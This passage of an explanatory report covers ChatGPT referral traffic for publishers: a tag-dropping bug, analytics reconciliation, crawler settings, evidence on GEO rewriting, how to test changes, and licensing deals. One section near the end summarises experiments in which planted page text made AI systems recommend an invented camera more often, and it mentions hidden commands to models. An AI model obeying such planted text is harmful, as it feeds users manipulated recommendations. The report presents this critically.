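Total visits to these sites fell by 17% during the bug, so missing tags don't account for all of the 57% drop in identified ChatGPT visits. If ChatGPT visits had also fallen by 17%, 83 of every 100 would have remained. Clickport could identify only 43, so about half of the expected visits were missing. The sample is small, with about 1,200 ChatGPT visits between September 22 and October 22, but the timing matches Adobe's.

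The quick recovery is further evidence that readers hadn't left. But the fix restored only the tag. Afterward, 95% of the ChatGPT visits Clickport identified had no referrer, up from about two-thirds before the bug. If OpenAI drops the tag again, analytics tools could stop recognizing nearly all of these visits as coming from ChatGPT.

Smarty (2026), in *How to (& Why) Track Organic Traffic from ChatGPT in GA4*, wrote on December 1 that ChatGPT loses tags with each update, which seems too strong given the October recovery. The Chinese business site 新浪财经 (Sina Finance, 2026), in *ChatGPT外链不带来源信息了，做SEO的AI渠道归因该怎么做？*, dated a similar problem in the mobile app to October 29. The article is a weak source because it credits figures matching Huesler's to a different company. A publisher can check this claim by comparing its ChatGPT sessions on phones before and after October 29.

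Google's Gemini has the same problem. Rijo (2026), in *Google Gemini drops UTM tags from cited links after three weeks*, reported that tagged visits from Gemini fell from a peak of 83 a day to 3 in one consultant's records.

Publishers should mark October 8 to 15 as unreliable in their reports and leave those days out of comparisons. Otherwise November may look like a strong month for ChatGPT traffic just because October's visits were mislabelled. Adding an estimate of the missing visits to the total would be riskier, since nobody can identify them individually.

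### A worked reconciliation

Business Hub opened almost four weeks after the fix began, so site owners couldn't use its clicks to investigate the October fall then, but they can now. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the Hub reports 1,000 clicks for The Layover over 28 days. Google Analytics records 800 sessions from these clicks and labels 600 as ChatGPT and 200 as Direct. The remaining 200 clicks produce no separate session because of blocked scripts, refused consent, slow pages or repeated clicks.

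In practice, the magazine would see only the 1,000 clicks and the 600 ChatGPT sessions. The 200 in Direct would be mixed with thousands of others. But those two numbers are enough to calculate a baseline of 0.6 (600 divided by 1,000).

If the ratio later falls to 0.3 while Hub clicks stay at 1,000, analytics is identifying only half as many of those clicks as before. That points to a tracking fault rather than lost readers. The table adds 5,000 Direct sessions from other sources to show how The Layover could narrow down the cause.

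| What happened | Hub clicks | ChatGPT sessions | Ratio | Direct sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal period | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 5,200 |
| Half of the identified visits lose their source | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 5,500 |
| Half as many people click in ChatGPT | 500 | 300 | 0.6 | 5,100 |
| The site's analytics misses half of all visits | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 2,600 |
| OpenAI changes its method and counts twice as many clicks | 2,000 | 600 | 0.3 | 5,200 |

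If Direct rises by about 300, as in the second row, missing tags are the most likely cause. If so, the increase should appear on the articles that usually get visits from ChatGPT. Someone at the magazine can ask ChatGPT a few questions, click its links and check whether each address still has the tag. They should try links in both the answer and the sources panel, on a computer and in the mobile app. In October, testing only the sources panel would not have revealed the fault.

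If Direct falls as well, the problem is probably on the magazine's own site, such as a new consent banner. Google Search Console is a useful comparison because it also counts clicks before a page loads. Its total is usually higher than the number of sessions in Google Analytics, as *GA4 Says 400 Sessions. Search Console Says 600 Clicks. Who's Right?* explains. If the ratio of Google sessions to Google clicks falls at the same time as the ChatGPT ratio, ChatGPT's links are unlikely to be the cause.

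The ratio is only fair if both numbers cover the same dates and websites. Google Analytics can take a day or two to finish processing recent sessions, so The Layover should wait before recording its figure. It could calculate a seven-day ratio each week and use the median of the first six or eight as its baseline, leaving out any week with a known fault.

The ratio will also vary by chance. With 1,000 clicks and a long-run ratio of 0.6, most results would fall between about 0.57 and 0.63. With 24 clicks, the result could easily be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79. Small sites should use the 28-day total and ignore all but very large changes.

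The Layover should compare its ratio only with its own past results. It has no reason to aim for 1 or to assume that 0.6 is normal. A magazine whose readers mostly use the ChatGPT app and block tracking could have a much lower ratio than a suitcase shop, even if both had set up their analytics perfectly.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Hub clicks with a site's own analytics yet. The closest evidence is about ChatGPT ads. TrueROAS's *ChatGPT Ads Are Over-Attributing Clicks* repeats an advertiser's complaint that OpenAI reported 50 clicks a day when the true number was "more like 5-10". That would be 0.1 to 0.2 actual clicks for each reported click. Hub users have reason to check their own numbers, but this is one person's account of a paid product, so it isn't a good guide to the ratio they will find.

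### Visits that follow an answer without a click

Neither the Hub's click total nor the site's ChatGPT sessions include people who read about a brand in ChatGPT and visit its site later by another route. If someone sees Harrow in an answer and searches for the name that evening, Google Analytics will probably label the visit Organic Search. If they type Harrow's address instead, the label will be Direct. The Hub may have counted the mention, but it can't connect it to the visit.

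DesignRush reported research on website visits that followed the use of an AI assistant. Of these visits, 55.9% came through search and 19.9% were direct, while only a fraction appeared as AI referrals. When the assistant recommended American Express, 7.2% of people visited its website and 3.1% visited a competitor's. For Capital One, the figures were 14.2% and 3.8%.

This makes it plausible that many visits follow an answer without a click, but it doesn't show that the answer caused them all. Someone who asks an assistant about American Express may already be thinking of applying for one of its cards. A better test would compare similar people who saw answers with and without the recommendation.

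In *Why GA4 under reports ChatGPT traffic*, Airefs, a company that sells AI visibility services, suggests that actual ChatGPT traffic is usually five to ten times what a dashboard shows. ChatGPT accounted for about 2% of Airefs' own traffic in Google Analytics, but over 20% of its new customers said ChatGPT or another AI had led them to the company. Airefs treats this difference as a tenfold undercount.

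However, the first percentage is a share of all visits, while the second is a share of people who signed up. If ChatGPT visitors were much more likely to sign up, both figures could be right without any hidden visits. People who buy AI visibility services are also unusually likely to use AI. This evidence therefore doesn't justify multiplying other publishers' ChatGPT sessions by five or ten.

A figure of 70.6% also needs care because two sources define it differently. SearchPilot's *AI traffic source reference*, citing the analytics company Loamly, gives it as the share of AI traffic that Google Analytics puts in Direct. Clickport describes the same finding as the share of AI visits that arrived without a referrer. These aren't the same measure, because a visit without a referrer can still carry ChatGPT's tag.

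Clickport suggests comparing three trends for a rough indication: Direct's share of sessions, identified visits from AI services, and how often the brand's name appears in Google Search, according to Search Console. If all three rise together, people may be finding the brand through AI and visiting later. A television appearance could also increase Direct visits and brand searches, so it helps to record publicity and other events.

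Asking customers, as Khim advised, can fill in some of the rest. The Layover could add "How did you first hear about us?" to its subscription form, with ChatGPT as a choice. It should keep the answers separate from its session counts, because a subscriber who clicked a link in ChatGPT would appear in both.

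## Changing pages and testing whether it helped

The best-supported page change is ordinary editing, so that one clear paragraph answers the question people ask. Most other GEO advice has weak support, and few sites get enough clicks from ChatGPT for Business Hub data alone to show whether a change worked. It makes sense to start with faults that can keep a site out of answers, then correct wrong facts, and rewrite pages last.

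### Letting OpenAI's search crawler in

A site's robots.txt file tells automated visitors which pages they may request. If it blocks OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, the site is much less likely to appear in answers, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT indexing tool*. GPTBot, the training crawler, has its own setting. The trade site Search Engine World points out that the two are independent, so a publisher can appear in ChatGPT's search while refusing to let OpenAI train on its articles:

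```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A change to the file can take about 24 hours to affect search. A publisher in a licensing dispute has more reason to block GPTBot than Harrow does, since Harrow benefits if future models can describe its suitcases.

ChatGPT-User, which opens pages during a conversation, is harder to control. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that this agent would obey robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. A publisher that wants to keep it out needs a login, a paywall or a block on the server.

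Each subdomain needs its own robots.txt file, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, so The Layover's shop could be closed to OAI-SearchBot while its articles are open. A firewall can also block the crawler even if robots.txt allows it. The server logs will show whether the crawler is receiving pages or errors.

### Choosing what to work on

The next step is to correct the Hub profile, which takes a few minutes. The site's editors should then list the subjects they most want ChatGPT to cite them for, before they look at the discovery topics. Otherwise they could easily treat whatever appears in the Hub as their original goal.

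Suppose The Layover's list has carry-on luggage, hotels and packing advice, and the Hub shows carry-on luggage and travel insurance. ChatGPT already cites the magazine on luggage, so better luggage pages have a good chance of being found. Hotels may be missing because the magazine has no page that answers a common question about them, or because the Hub shows only five subjects and hotels ranked sixth. Trying a few prompts about hotels will help show which explanation is right.

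Within a subject, the best pages to start with are those that already get visits from ChatGPT. They are visible enough for an improvement to matter and get enough visits for the magazine to measure it.

### What experiments on rewriting have found

Marketers often say that GEO can raise visibility by 40%. The figure comes from *GEO*, the 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that gave the field its name. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies by Martinez (2026), Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the top five Google results for each of 10,000 questions. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and recorded how much of the answer came from it, with more weight for text near the top. The table shows some of the results.

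| Change to the page | Its weighted share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Repeating keywords | 17.7% |
| Citing sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent writing | 24.7% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%. It doesn't mean 41% more citations or visitors, because the researchers had already given the model the page. A page that ChatGPT's search never finds would gain nothing. Citing sources more than doubled the share for pages initially ranked fifth but cut it by 30% for pages initially ranked first.

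Later experiments have mostly been discouraging. In C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a significant gain. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance could explain one or two of those. Gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. In E-GEO, a benchmark for online shopping, ten of 15 rules of thumb had no effect or a negative one.

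SAGEO Arena, which put the search step back in, shows what should worry publishers most, that rewriting a page can make it harder to find even while making it easier to quote. The study rewrote the body text of pages and then made the system find them among 171,003 documents. The rewritten pages appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often, and the system cited them 6% less often.

Vishwakarma and colleagues ran 252,000 trials on six language models and found that which page a model cited first depended most on the page's relevance to the question and its position in the list. Stating prices and showing a recent date helped somewhat, while changing only the formatting did little.

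### What comparisons of real pages add

These experiments can show cause and effect, but only in artificial conditions. Studies of real citations cover pages that AI services found on their own, but a feature that often appears on cited pages may have nothing to do with why the services cited them.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to three AI services every day for 90 days and collected 396,188 citations. They looked at features that GEO advisers often recommend, first across all websites and then only between pages of the same website.

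| Feature | More or fewer citations, across websites | Within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ section | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup (labels that describe a page to software) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. FAQ sections look useful in the first column, which compares pages across websites, because the most-cited sites have them on 43% of pages, compared with 23% at the least-cited sites.

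Pages with a paragraph close in meaning to a question people ask did have more citations from ChatGPT. A page that was one standard deviation (a typical difference between pages) better on this measure than others on its site had 9.5% more. Pages whose titles matched a question had more citations from Gemini but not from ChatGPT, which rewrites questions into its own searches. Links from other websites also mattered much less for ChatGPT than for Gemini.

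The effect is modest. All the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while a page's frequency and rank in ChatGPT's search results explained 32%. ChatGPT's search is also different from Google's. Of the pages it returned, 97% were missing from Google's top 50, although half of their websites appeared there. Chen and Koudas used a small model through OpenAI's API, so the exact figures may not apply to ChatGPT's website.

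Resoneo's (2026) study of more than 1,200 answers suggests why one paragraph could matter so much. ChatGPT opened the page itself in only slightly more than one in 80 cases, and otherwise worked from about three lines of text. Ahrefs similarly concluded in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* that the title, extract and web address largely determine the first selection. Chen and Koudas give titles less credit. Ahrefs cautions that comparing cited with uncited pages can mistake quirks of the data for real patterns.

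So a good edit for The Layover might be small. Suppose its old Harrow review opens with a delayed train in Lisbon and doesn't mention the wheels until the sixth paragraph. The editor could start with "After 40 flights, our Harrow carry-on was badly scratched, but its wheels and zips still worked." This answers a question people ask, uses evidence the magazine gathered itself, and also saves human readers time. A clearer title is still worth having for Google and readers.

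Harrow has a harder task, because ChatGPT's bias for or against a brand can outweigh the facts on a page. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind their ChatGPT data identical product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names, and told it that the names meant nothing. One description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Southern (2026), in *Some Brands On ChatGPT’s Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions*, reported that brands ChatGPT rarely named without searching also appeared less when it did search, even if the pages it cited covered them.

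Reviews on other sites may help a little-known brand more than edits to its own pages. In a second set of questions, about software from small companies, the odds that ChatGPT named a company were about 40 times higher when it cited a page on another site that named the company. This is a correlation, and better companies probably get more reviews. But sending The Layover a suitcase to test costs Harrow very little.

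### ChatGPT's shift towards primary sources

Sites can't fully control whether ChatGPT cites them, because the kinds of website it tends to cite change over time. On October 12, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health, research and regulator sites had climbed ChatGPT's US citation ranks while explainers had fallen, according to Ahrefs data.

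Other companies had seen something similar in August. Searchable found that regulators gained citations and review sites paid by commission lost them, while 85.9% of the brands it tracked had their own websites cited more often than two weeks earlier. In Brandlight's *The Direct Line* (2026), third-party pages' share of ChatGPT's citations fell in all five industries studied. In health insurance, that share fell from 69.7% to 50.3% in a week.

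If this continues, The Layover's explainer on travel insurance is more at risk than its suitcase tests. Insurers and regulators can explain a policy themselves, but nobody else has the magazine's test results. Harrow should make sure its site gives exact sizes, weights and warranty terms, since ChatGPT may now be more likely to take them from there.

The Ahrefs data also showed that most answers to free, logged-out users skipped web search. Editing a page can't affect those answers, except perhaps through the training of a later model. In cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, ChatGPT searched the web for 86% of commercial prompts and 1% of informational ones, so it makes more sense to edit pages that help people choose a product than general explainers. The search rate can also change quickly. In September 2025, the search data company SISTRIX saw web lookups in logged-out sessions fall from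 above 15% of responses to under 2.5% in about two weeks, according to Fuel Online's *ChatGPT web lookups plunged, and publishers should care* (2025).

### A test on a live website

Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect on whether AI services find a page. The most useful live test in the survey comes from *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026). Watanabe and Nakayashiki, who wrote it, work at Glasp, a service for saving highlights from web pages. In January 2026 they changed one part of its site, a huge collection of questions and answers about YouTube videos. They turned titles into questions, put a short answer at the top, merged duplicate addresses and created missing pages that AI bots had requested. They didn't change pages that earned meaningful traffic from Google.

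By May, ChatGPT visits to the changed section had grown 6.1-fold, while visits to the rest of the site, which had not been changed, had grown 3.5-fold. After allowing for that wider growth, they estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval of 1.31 to 2.54.

Even that estimate is uncertain. When they applied the same method to earlier dates when nothing had happened, they sometimes found jumps of a similar size. The changed section had also been gaining on the rest of the site before January, and some of its later growth came from having more pages. The work may well have helped, but most of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

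### Designing a test

The Hub's single total can't show which page gained traffic, but a site's own landing-page data can. Suppose The Layover wants to find out whether new opening paragraphs bring more visits from ChatGPT. It could sort 40 suitcase reviews into pairs with similar ChatGPT traffic, flip a coin to choose which review in each pair gets a new opening paragraph, and leave the other unchanged for comparison.

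Without the coin, an editor would naturally pick the reviews that had just lost traffic, and many of those would recover anyway. *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 2026) tracked about 37,500 citations across five AI tools for 20 days. Depending on the tool, between 50% and 83% had disappeared by the next day, but about three-quarters of those returned within the 20 days. Someone who edited a page the day its citation disappeared would often see the citation return and credit the edit.

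Suppose ChatGPT visits to the 20 rewritten reviews rise from 200 to 320 over 28 days, a 60% increase, while visits to the 20 comparison pages rise from 200 to 260, a 30% increase for some unrelated reason. Dividing 1.6 by 1.3 gives 1.23, so the best estimate is that the rewrite increased visits by 23%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 59%, so the result is promising, but the rewrite may have had no effect.

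Staggering the changes gives a further check. The Layover could rewrite ten reviews in early January and wait five weeks to rewrite the other ten. If visits to each batch rise soon after it is rewritten, the new paragraphs are the likely reason, but if visits to both batches rise on the same day, ChatGPT has probably changed.

The magazine should change one thing at a time, record the date of each change and keep the old text. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes a larger experiment, using five versions of each page to separate the effects of headings, evidence and a closer match to the question. Few publishers have enough traffic for five groups, but two are enough. The 28-day count should start once the server logs show that OAI-SearchBot has fetched the new version.

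### How many clicks are enough

Suppose the Hub showed 24 clicks in one 28-day period and 36 in the next, after Harrow rewrote its product pages. The 50% rise could easily be due to chance rather than the rewrite.

If clicks arrive independently at a steady average rate, the total still varies from one period to the next, following a Poisson distribution. A count of 24 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36 for the long-run average.

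A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the underlying rate hadn't changed. For 24 and 36 clicks it is about 0.16. This p-value is two-sided, meaning it counts falls as well as rises, because a rewrite can also reduce clicks. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. Harrow would need at least 41 clicks in the second period to reach that, since 40 would give about 0.06.

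Sites with more clicks can detect smaller changes:

| Clicks before | Clicks needed after for p below 0.05 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 41 | 71% |
| 100 | 131 | 31% |
| 400 | 459 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1,091 | 9% |

These thresholds are slightly optimistic. One reader may click three links in an answer, so clicks aren't fully independent and totals vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

A p-value of 0.16 means that 28 days was too short to tell whether Harrow's rewrite worked. If clicks continued at the same two rates, three 28-day periods before the rewrite and three after would give 72 and 108 clicks, and the p-value would fall to about 0.01. Harrow should choose the length of the test in advance. If it checks every week and stops as soon as the result looks good, it will eventually find a "significant" rise by luck.

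The Hub's total also dilutes the effect of changing a few pages. If the rewritten pages bring in 100 of The Layover's 1,000 clicks and then get 50% more clicks, the total rises only to 1,050, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

### False signals

Changes to ChatGPT are the most common reason to distrust a before-and-after comparison. In November, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) described falls of up to 90% in ChatGPT's citations of major publishers whose Google rankings were stable. seoClarity, which sells search marketing software, found large drops in the number of sources per answer on March 8 and April 19. A site that finished a redesign on March 7 might have wrongly blamed the redesign for a loss of citations.

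Sometimes the data collection is at fault. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of citations fell by 86.4% in August, from 3.83% to 0.52%. Promptwatch, which measured the drop, said the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT chooses sources, but it couldn't rule out a problem with its own data.

Large swings in citations are normal even for famous websites. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) lists Wikipedia first, with 10.1% of the citations that went to the top sites. The second-place site had lost 32% of its citations in a month, and nine of the 50 sites were new to the list.

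Clicks can also change while citations stay the same. OpenAI may make links more or less prominent, as it did in May 2026, or drop the tags that let analytics software recognize ChatGPT visits. Seasons and news also affect what people ask about. Harrow would expect more questions about suitcases before the summer holidays, so a rewrite in May would seem successful by July whether or not it helped. If a large airline cut its cabin bag size, every page about carry-on luggage might gain readers within a day, including pages nobody had edited for years.

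Comparison pages deal with most of these problems if they cover similar subjects. Hotel reviews would be a poor comparison for suitcase reviews in the week of the airline's announcement. A diary of ChatGPT updates, promotions and relevant news helps explain the rest.

### The case against spending heavily

Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google’s Search Volume* (2026) estimated in February that Google sent websites 190 times as many visitors as ChatGPT. In April, Aleyda Solis looked at 40 leading US sites in travel, finance, property and shopping and also found that AI traffic was tiny compared with ordinary search traffic. For most publishers, a small increase in Google traffic would bring more readers than doubling their visits from ChatGPT.

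Linehan (2025), in *67% of ChatGPT’s Top 1,000 Citations Are Off-Limits to Marketers*, judged that marketers could hope to influence only a third of the 1,000 pages ChatGPT cited most. C-SEO Bench suggests that much of the advantage will disappear if every suitcase maker follows the same advice.

ChatGPT's audience is growing, but the usual argument that early work will pay off later is a weak reason to hire anyone, because Glasp's unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold. A better argument is that visits understate ChatGPT's influence, because someone can read about Harrow in an answer and buy the suitcase in a shop. That could justify real spending by a company whose customers ask ChatGPT what to buy. It is a weaker reason for a magazine to spend if it earns money only when people visit.

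If Harrow paid a consultant $3,000 a month and its clicks doubled from 24 to 48, each extra click would cost $125. Opening the site to the crawler, correcting old facts and improving 20 opening paragraphs might take an editor a few days, and most of that work would also help readers who arrive from Google. Most sites should do this work and pay for more only if their own test shows a clear gain.

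### Attempts to manipulate answers

Some people try to influence AI answers with manipulative text. Martinez describes experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, who planted text on pages they controlled to make AI systems favour certain products. In one experiment, a system recommended an invented camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34%. The experiments show that this kind of manipulation worked in practice, but AI companies have changed their products since then, so the same text might not work today.

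A more common tactic is the self-serving list, such as a "best carry-on suitcases" article in which Harrow ranks itself first. Seer Interactive's *The listicle window is closing in AI search* found that ChatGPT's citations of list articles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. A general drop in citations could account for about half of that fall, so it may not have been a crackdown on self-promotion. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* reported that answers to questions about product categories cited fewer pages of every kind early in the year, down from an average of 7.3 to 6.1.

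A business that cheats could fail OpenAI's integrity checks or lose its product listings or Business Agent. It is unclear whether OpenAI also makes ChatGPT less likely to cite websites that use hidden instructions or fake reviews. A company that tries these tactics risks its profile and reputation for a gain that may disappear with the next model. Fake reviews are also illegal in many countries.

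Martinez suggests judging a change by whether the facts stay true, whether readers can verify the evidence, whether the page contains hidden commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose. By those tests, Harrow can publish a comparison with its rivals if it says who wrote the comparison, gets the rivals' prices and weights right, and doesn't invent faults in their suitcases.

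## Judging what ChatGPT visibility is worth to a publisher

Most publishers earn very little from clicks from ChatGPT. Under plausible assumptions, 1,000 clicks bring a travel magazine about $80. A licensing deal could be worth far more, but OpenAI has signed relatively few publishers and has no plans to share its advertising revenue with them.

A shop can profit from an answer that nobody clicks, because the reader may still buy the product elsewhere. The Layover may have supplied the review behind ChatGPT's recommendation of a Harrow suitcase. Without a licence, though, it earns money only if the reader visits its site and then sees an ad, buys through a commission link, or subscribes.

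Clicks are also usually worth more to a shop than to a magazine. If one visitor in 50 buys a suitcase that earns Harrow $60 in profit, 1,000 visits earn it $1,200. Few magazines could earn that much from 1,000 readers who each came for one article.

### How often people click

In late 2025, Vincent Terrasi, co-founder of the software company Draft & Goal, posted figures on LinkedIn from an OpenAI file about one publisher's pages. ChatGPT showed links to the top page 610,775 times, and users clicked them 4,238 times, a rate of 0.69%. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* traced the figures to his post.

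News reports called the file a leak, but Terrasi described it as one of OpenAI's confidential partner reports. His Search Engine Journal article, *Inside ChatGPT’s Confidential Report Visibility Metrics*, has different totals for the top page. It lists 518,000 appearances and 4,400 clicks, a click-through rate of about 0.85%. The two sets of totals may cover different pages or dates, but both rates are below 1%. Most other pages had much lower rates, typically 0.1%.

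The report's 2% rate per conversation is higher only because the page appeared about 2.8 times in each one.

Click rates also depended heavily on where the link appeared:

| Place | Clicks per 100 appearances |
|---|---|
| Main answer | 0.01 to 1.6 |
| Sidebar | 6 to 10 |
| Citations below the answer | 6 to 11 |

The main answer often had 100 times as many appearances as the other places, so it could still produce most of the clicks. At a click rate of 0.5%, 10,000 appearances in the main answer would bring 50 clicks, while 100 appearances in the sidebar at 8% would bring eight. People who look at the sidebar may already have decided to check the sources, which would raise its click rate.

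One month of figures from one publisher can't show that AI visibility was "skyrocketing" or that traffic was "evaporating", as Terrasi concluded. ChatGPT's referrals to publishers were in fact growing.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google using households' browsing records. Users visited at least one outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. A session can include many prompts, so the gap per question is probably even wider.

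However, people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website, such as rewriting an email. If only a third of sessions involved looking something up, and all the visits came from those sessions, their rate would be about 16%, roughly half of Google's.

### Who gained from the May 2026 change

On May 7, 2026, ChatGPT began turning brand names in its answers into prominent links. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* reports that referrals rose 157.7% from one week to the next. Homepage visits rose 354.7%, and their share of all ChatGPT referrals went from about 30% to about 60%.

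Brands gained the most. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, observed that ChatGPT put links to brands in the text of its answers but still put links at the bottom of answers about the news. Harrow welcomes visitors to its homepage, but ChatGPT mainly cites The Layover for individual reviews.

Publishers may also have gained visits. If 30 of every 100 visits went to homepages before the change, 70 went to other pages. Similarweb's percentages imply that those 70 grew to between 103 and 122, a rise of roughly half or more. But those pages include shops' product pages as well as articles, and the data covers only desktop computers, so the gain for publishers is unclear.

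Similarweb's full-year figures are more encouraging. According to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, visits from AI services rose 278% for news sites, compared with 312% for online marketplaces and 237% for travel sites.

Still, the pages ChatGPT cites are often different from the pages people visit. Aleyda Solis found that AI citations were spread across many informational pages, while clicks went mostly to homepages and pages where people buy something or use an account. A magazine can therefore gain citations without gaining many readers.

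Pachal connects the new links to OpenAI's advertising. He cites an analysis by the tracker company Profound suggesting that OpenAI uses clicks on those links to help train an ad-ranking system. He also notes that OpenAI began rolling out ads on the same day, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had been testing them since February.

### ChatGPT's share of publishers' traffic

The best figures come from Chartbeat, whose analytics software runs on thousands of news and media sites. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) first reported them in March. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* added Google's shares from early February. Discover is Google's feed of recommended articles.

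| Source | Share of publishers' page views | Change, December 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Discover | 14.9% | Down 15% |
| Google Search | 5.8% | Down 34% |
| All AI chatbots | Under 1% | ChatGPT alone up more than 200% |

Traffic from ChatGPT to publishers had grown quickly from almost nothing. In January 2025 it made up less than 0.1% of visits to 14 leading news publishers, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic To Publishers Remains Minimal*.

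Chartbeat's "under 1%" figure predates the May change, so some publishers may now be above it, though there is little sign of a large shift. In November, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) reported that AI referrals had grown but were still a small share of websites' traffic.

Southern (2026) reported in September, in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, that the yearly fall in publishers' Google search traffic had accelerated to 40%. A site with a million page views a month and Chartbeat's average traffic mix would get 58,000 of them from Google Search, and another 40% fall would cut that by about 23,000. Chatbots would send it fewer than 10,000, so their traffic would have to more than triple to make up the loss.

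Small publishers are in a worse position. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that search traffic fell 60% for small sites, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. A small magazine that hopes ChatGPT will make up for its lost Google readers therefore has a larger share of them to replace.

### Whether a licence brings more citations

In June 2026, ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals an average of 10.2 times each, compared with 6.9 times for pages from other publishers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported these results in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*. They come from Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells AI search monitoring. The companies matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI services to known licensing deals.

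The deals may not explain the difference, because OpenAI has mostly signed well-known English-language publishers, which ChatGPT might cite more often even without a contract. Deals also don't seem to help publishers on every platform. Publishers licensed to Google had slightly fewer citations per page than others in Google's AI Overviews, and those licensed to Perplexity did about as well as others on Perplexity.

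The same OpenAI partners also had 46% more citations per page across all seven services combined. Their articles may be more useful to AI systems in general, but the combined figure can't establish that because ChatGPT, one of the seven, supplied 57.9% of these publishers' citations.

Averages per cited page can also mislead. Suppose ChatGPT cites ten of a magazine's pages ten times each. If a deal leads ChatGPT to cite another ten pages twice each, the total rises from 100 citations to 120, but the average falls from ten to six. A better study would follow the same publishers before and after they sign deals and compare them with similar publishers that don't sign.

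In August, Search Engine Journal covered evidence that unlicensed publishers have the same access to OpenAI's search index as licensed ones. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) found that hundreds of outlets without a deal had entries of the same format, length and freshness as those of OpenAI's partners. Mohanadasan had earlier concluded from a single account that the index was a licensed tier, but withdrew that claim in July.

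Access to ChatGPT's search is therefore a poor reason to sign a licensing deal. A licence could still affect citations, since Resoneo examined how the index stored and served pages but did not test whether a licence made ChatGPT more likely to cite a page.

Abu-Fadel also mentions an analysis of data from TollBit, which monitors AI bots on publishers' sites. The analysis found that publishers with OpenAI deals had about seven times the ChatGPT click-through rate of those without. For a magazine that depends on visits, a higher click-through rate would matter more than extra citations. But readers may be more willing to click on a famous name, so a small magazine shouldn't expect the same result from signing a deal.

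### OpenAI's position and publishers' reply

Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, has told publishers not to expect click rates as high as a search engine's. Arnould (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026*, quotes him as saying in January that clicks are "naturally going to be lower" when people see answers as well as links, though he saw "headroom" for improvement. The May change showed that OpenAI could send more traffic by redesigning its links, though brands benefited most.

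Asked at a news industry congress in June whether OpenAI was considering sharing revenue from ads that appear beside publishers' content, Shetty replied, "Not at this point." Tobitt (2026), in *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*, reported that Shetty also didn't see traffic as the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT search. He talked instead about building loyalty among readers and about newsrooms using OpenAI's technology.

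He added that some partners find visitors from ChatGPT more valuable than others because they stay longer or are more likely to subscribe. Charles Read of Blooloop, a trade publication about visitor attractions, also said that visitors from ChatGPT spent longer on its site. These are anecdotes, but any publisher can check its own analytics for the same pattern.

Other AI companies have made more generous offers. ProRata has said it will give publishers half of the ad revenue from answers that use their content. Such a share is worth something only while the ads continue, and Perplexity, which began sharing ad revenue in late 2024, has since removed ads from its service.

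Many publishers reject the idea that OpenAI can use their work first and create value for them later. The day before Shetty spoke, A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, accused AI companies of "brazen theft". The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as are Ziff Davis, Alden's local newspapers, and groups of publishers in Canada and India. A higher click rate would help these companies' websites but wouldn't settle whether OpenAI needed permission to use their work.

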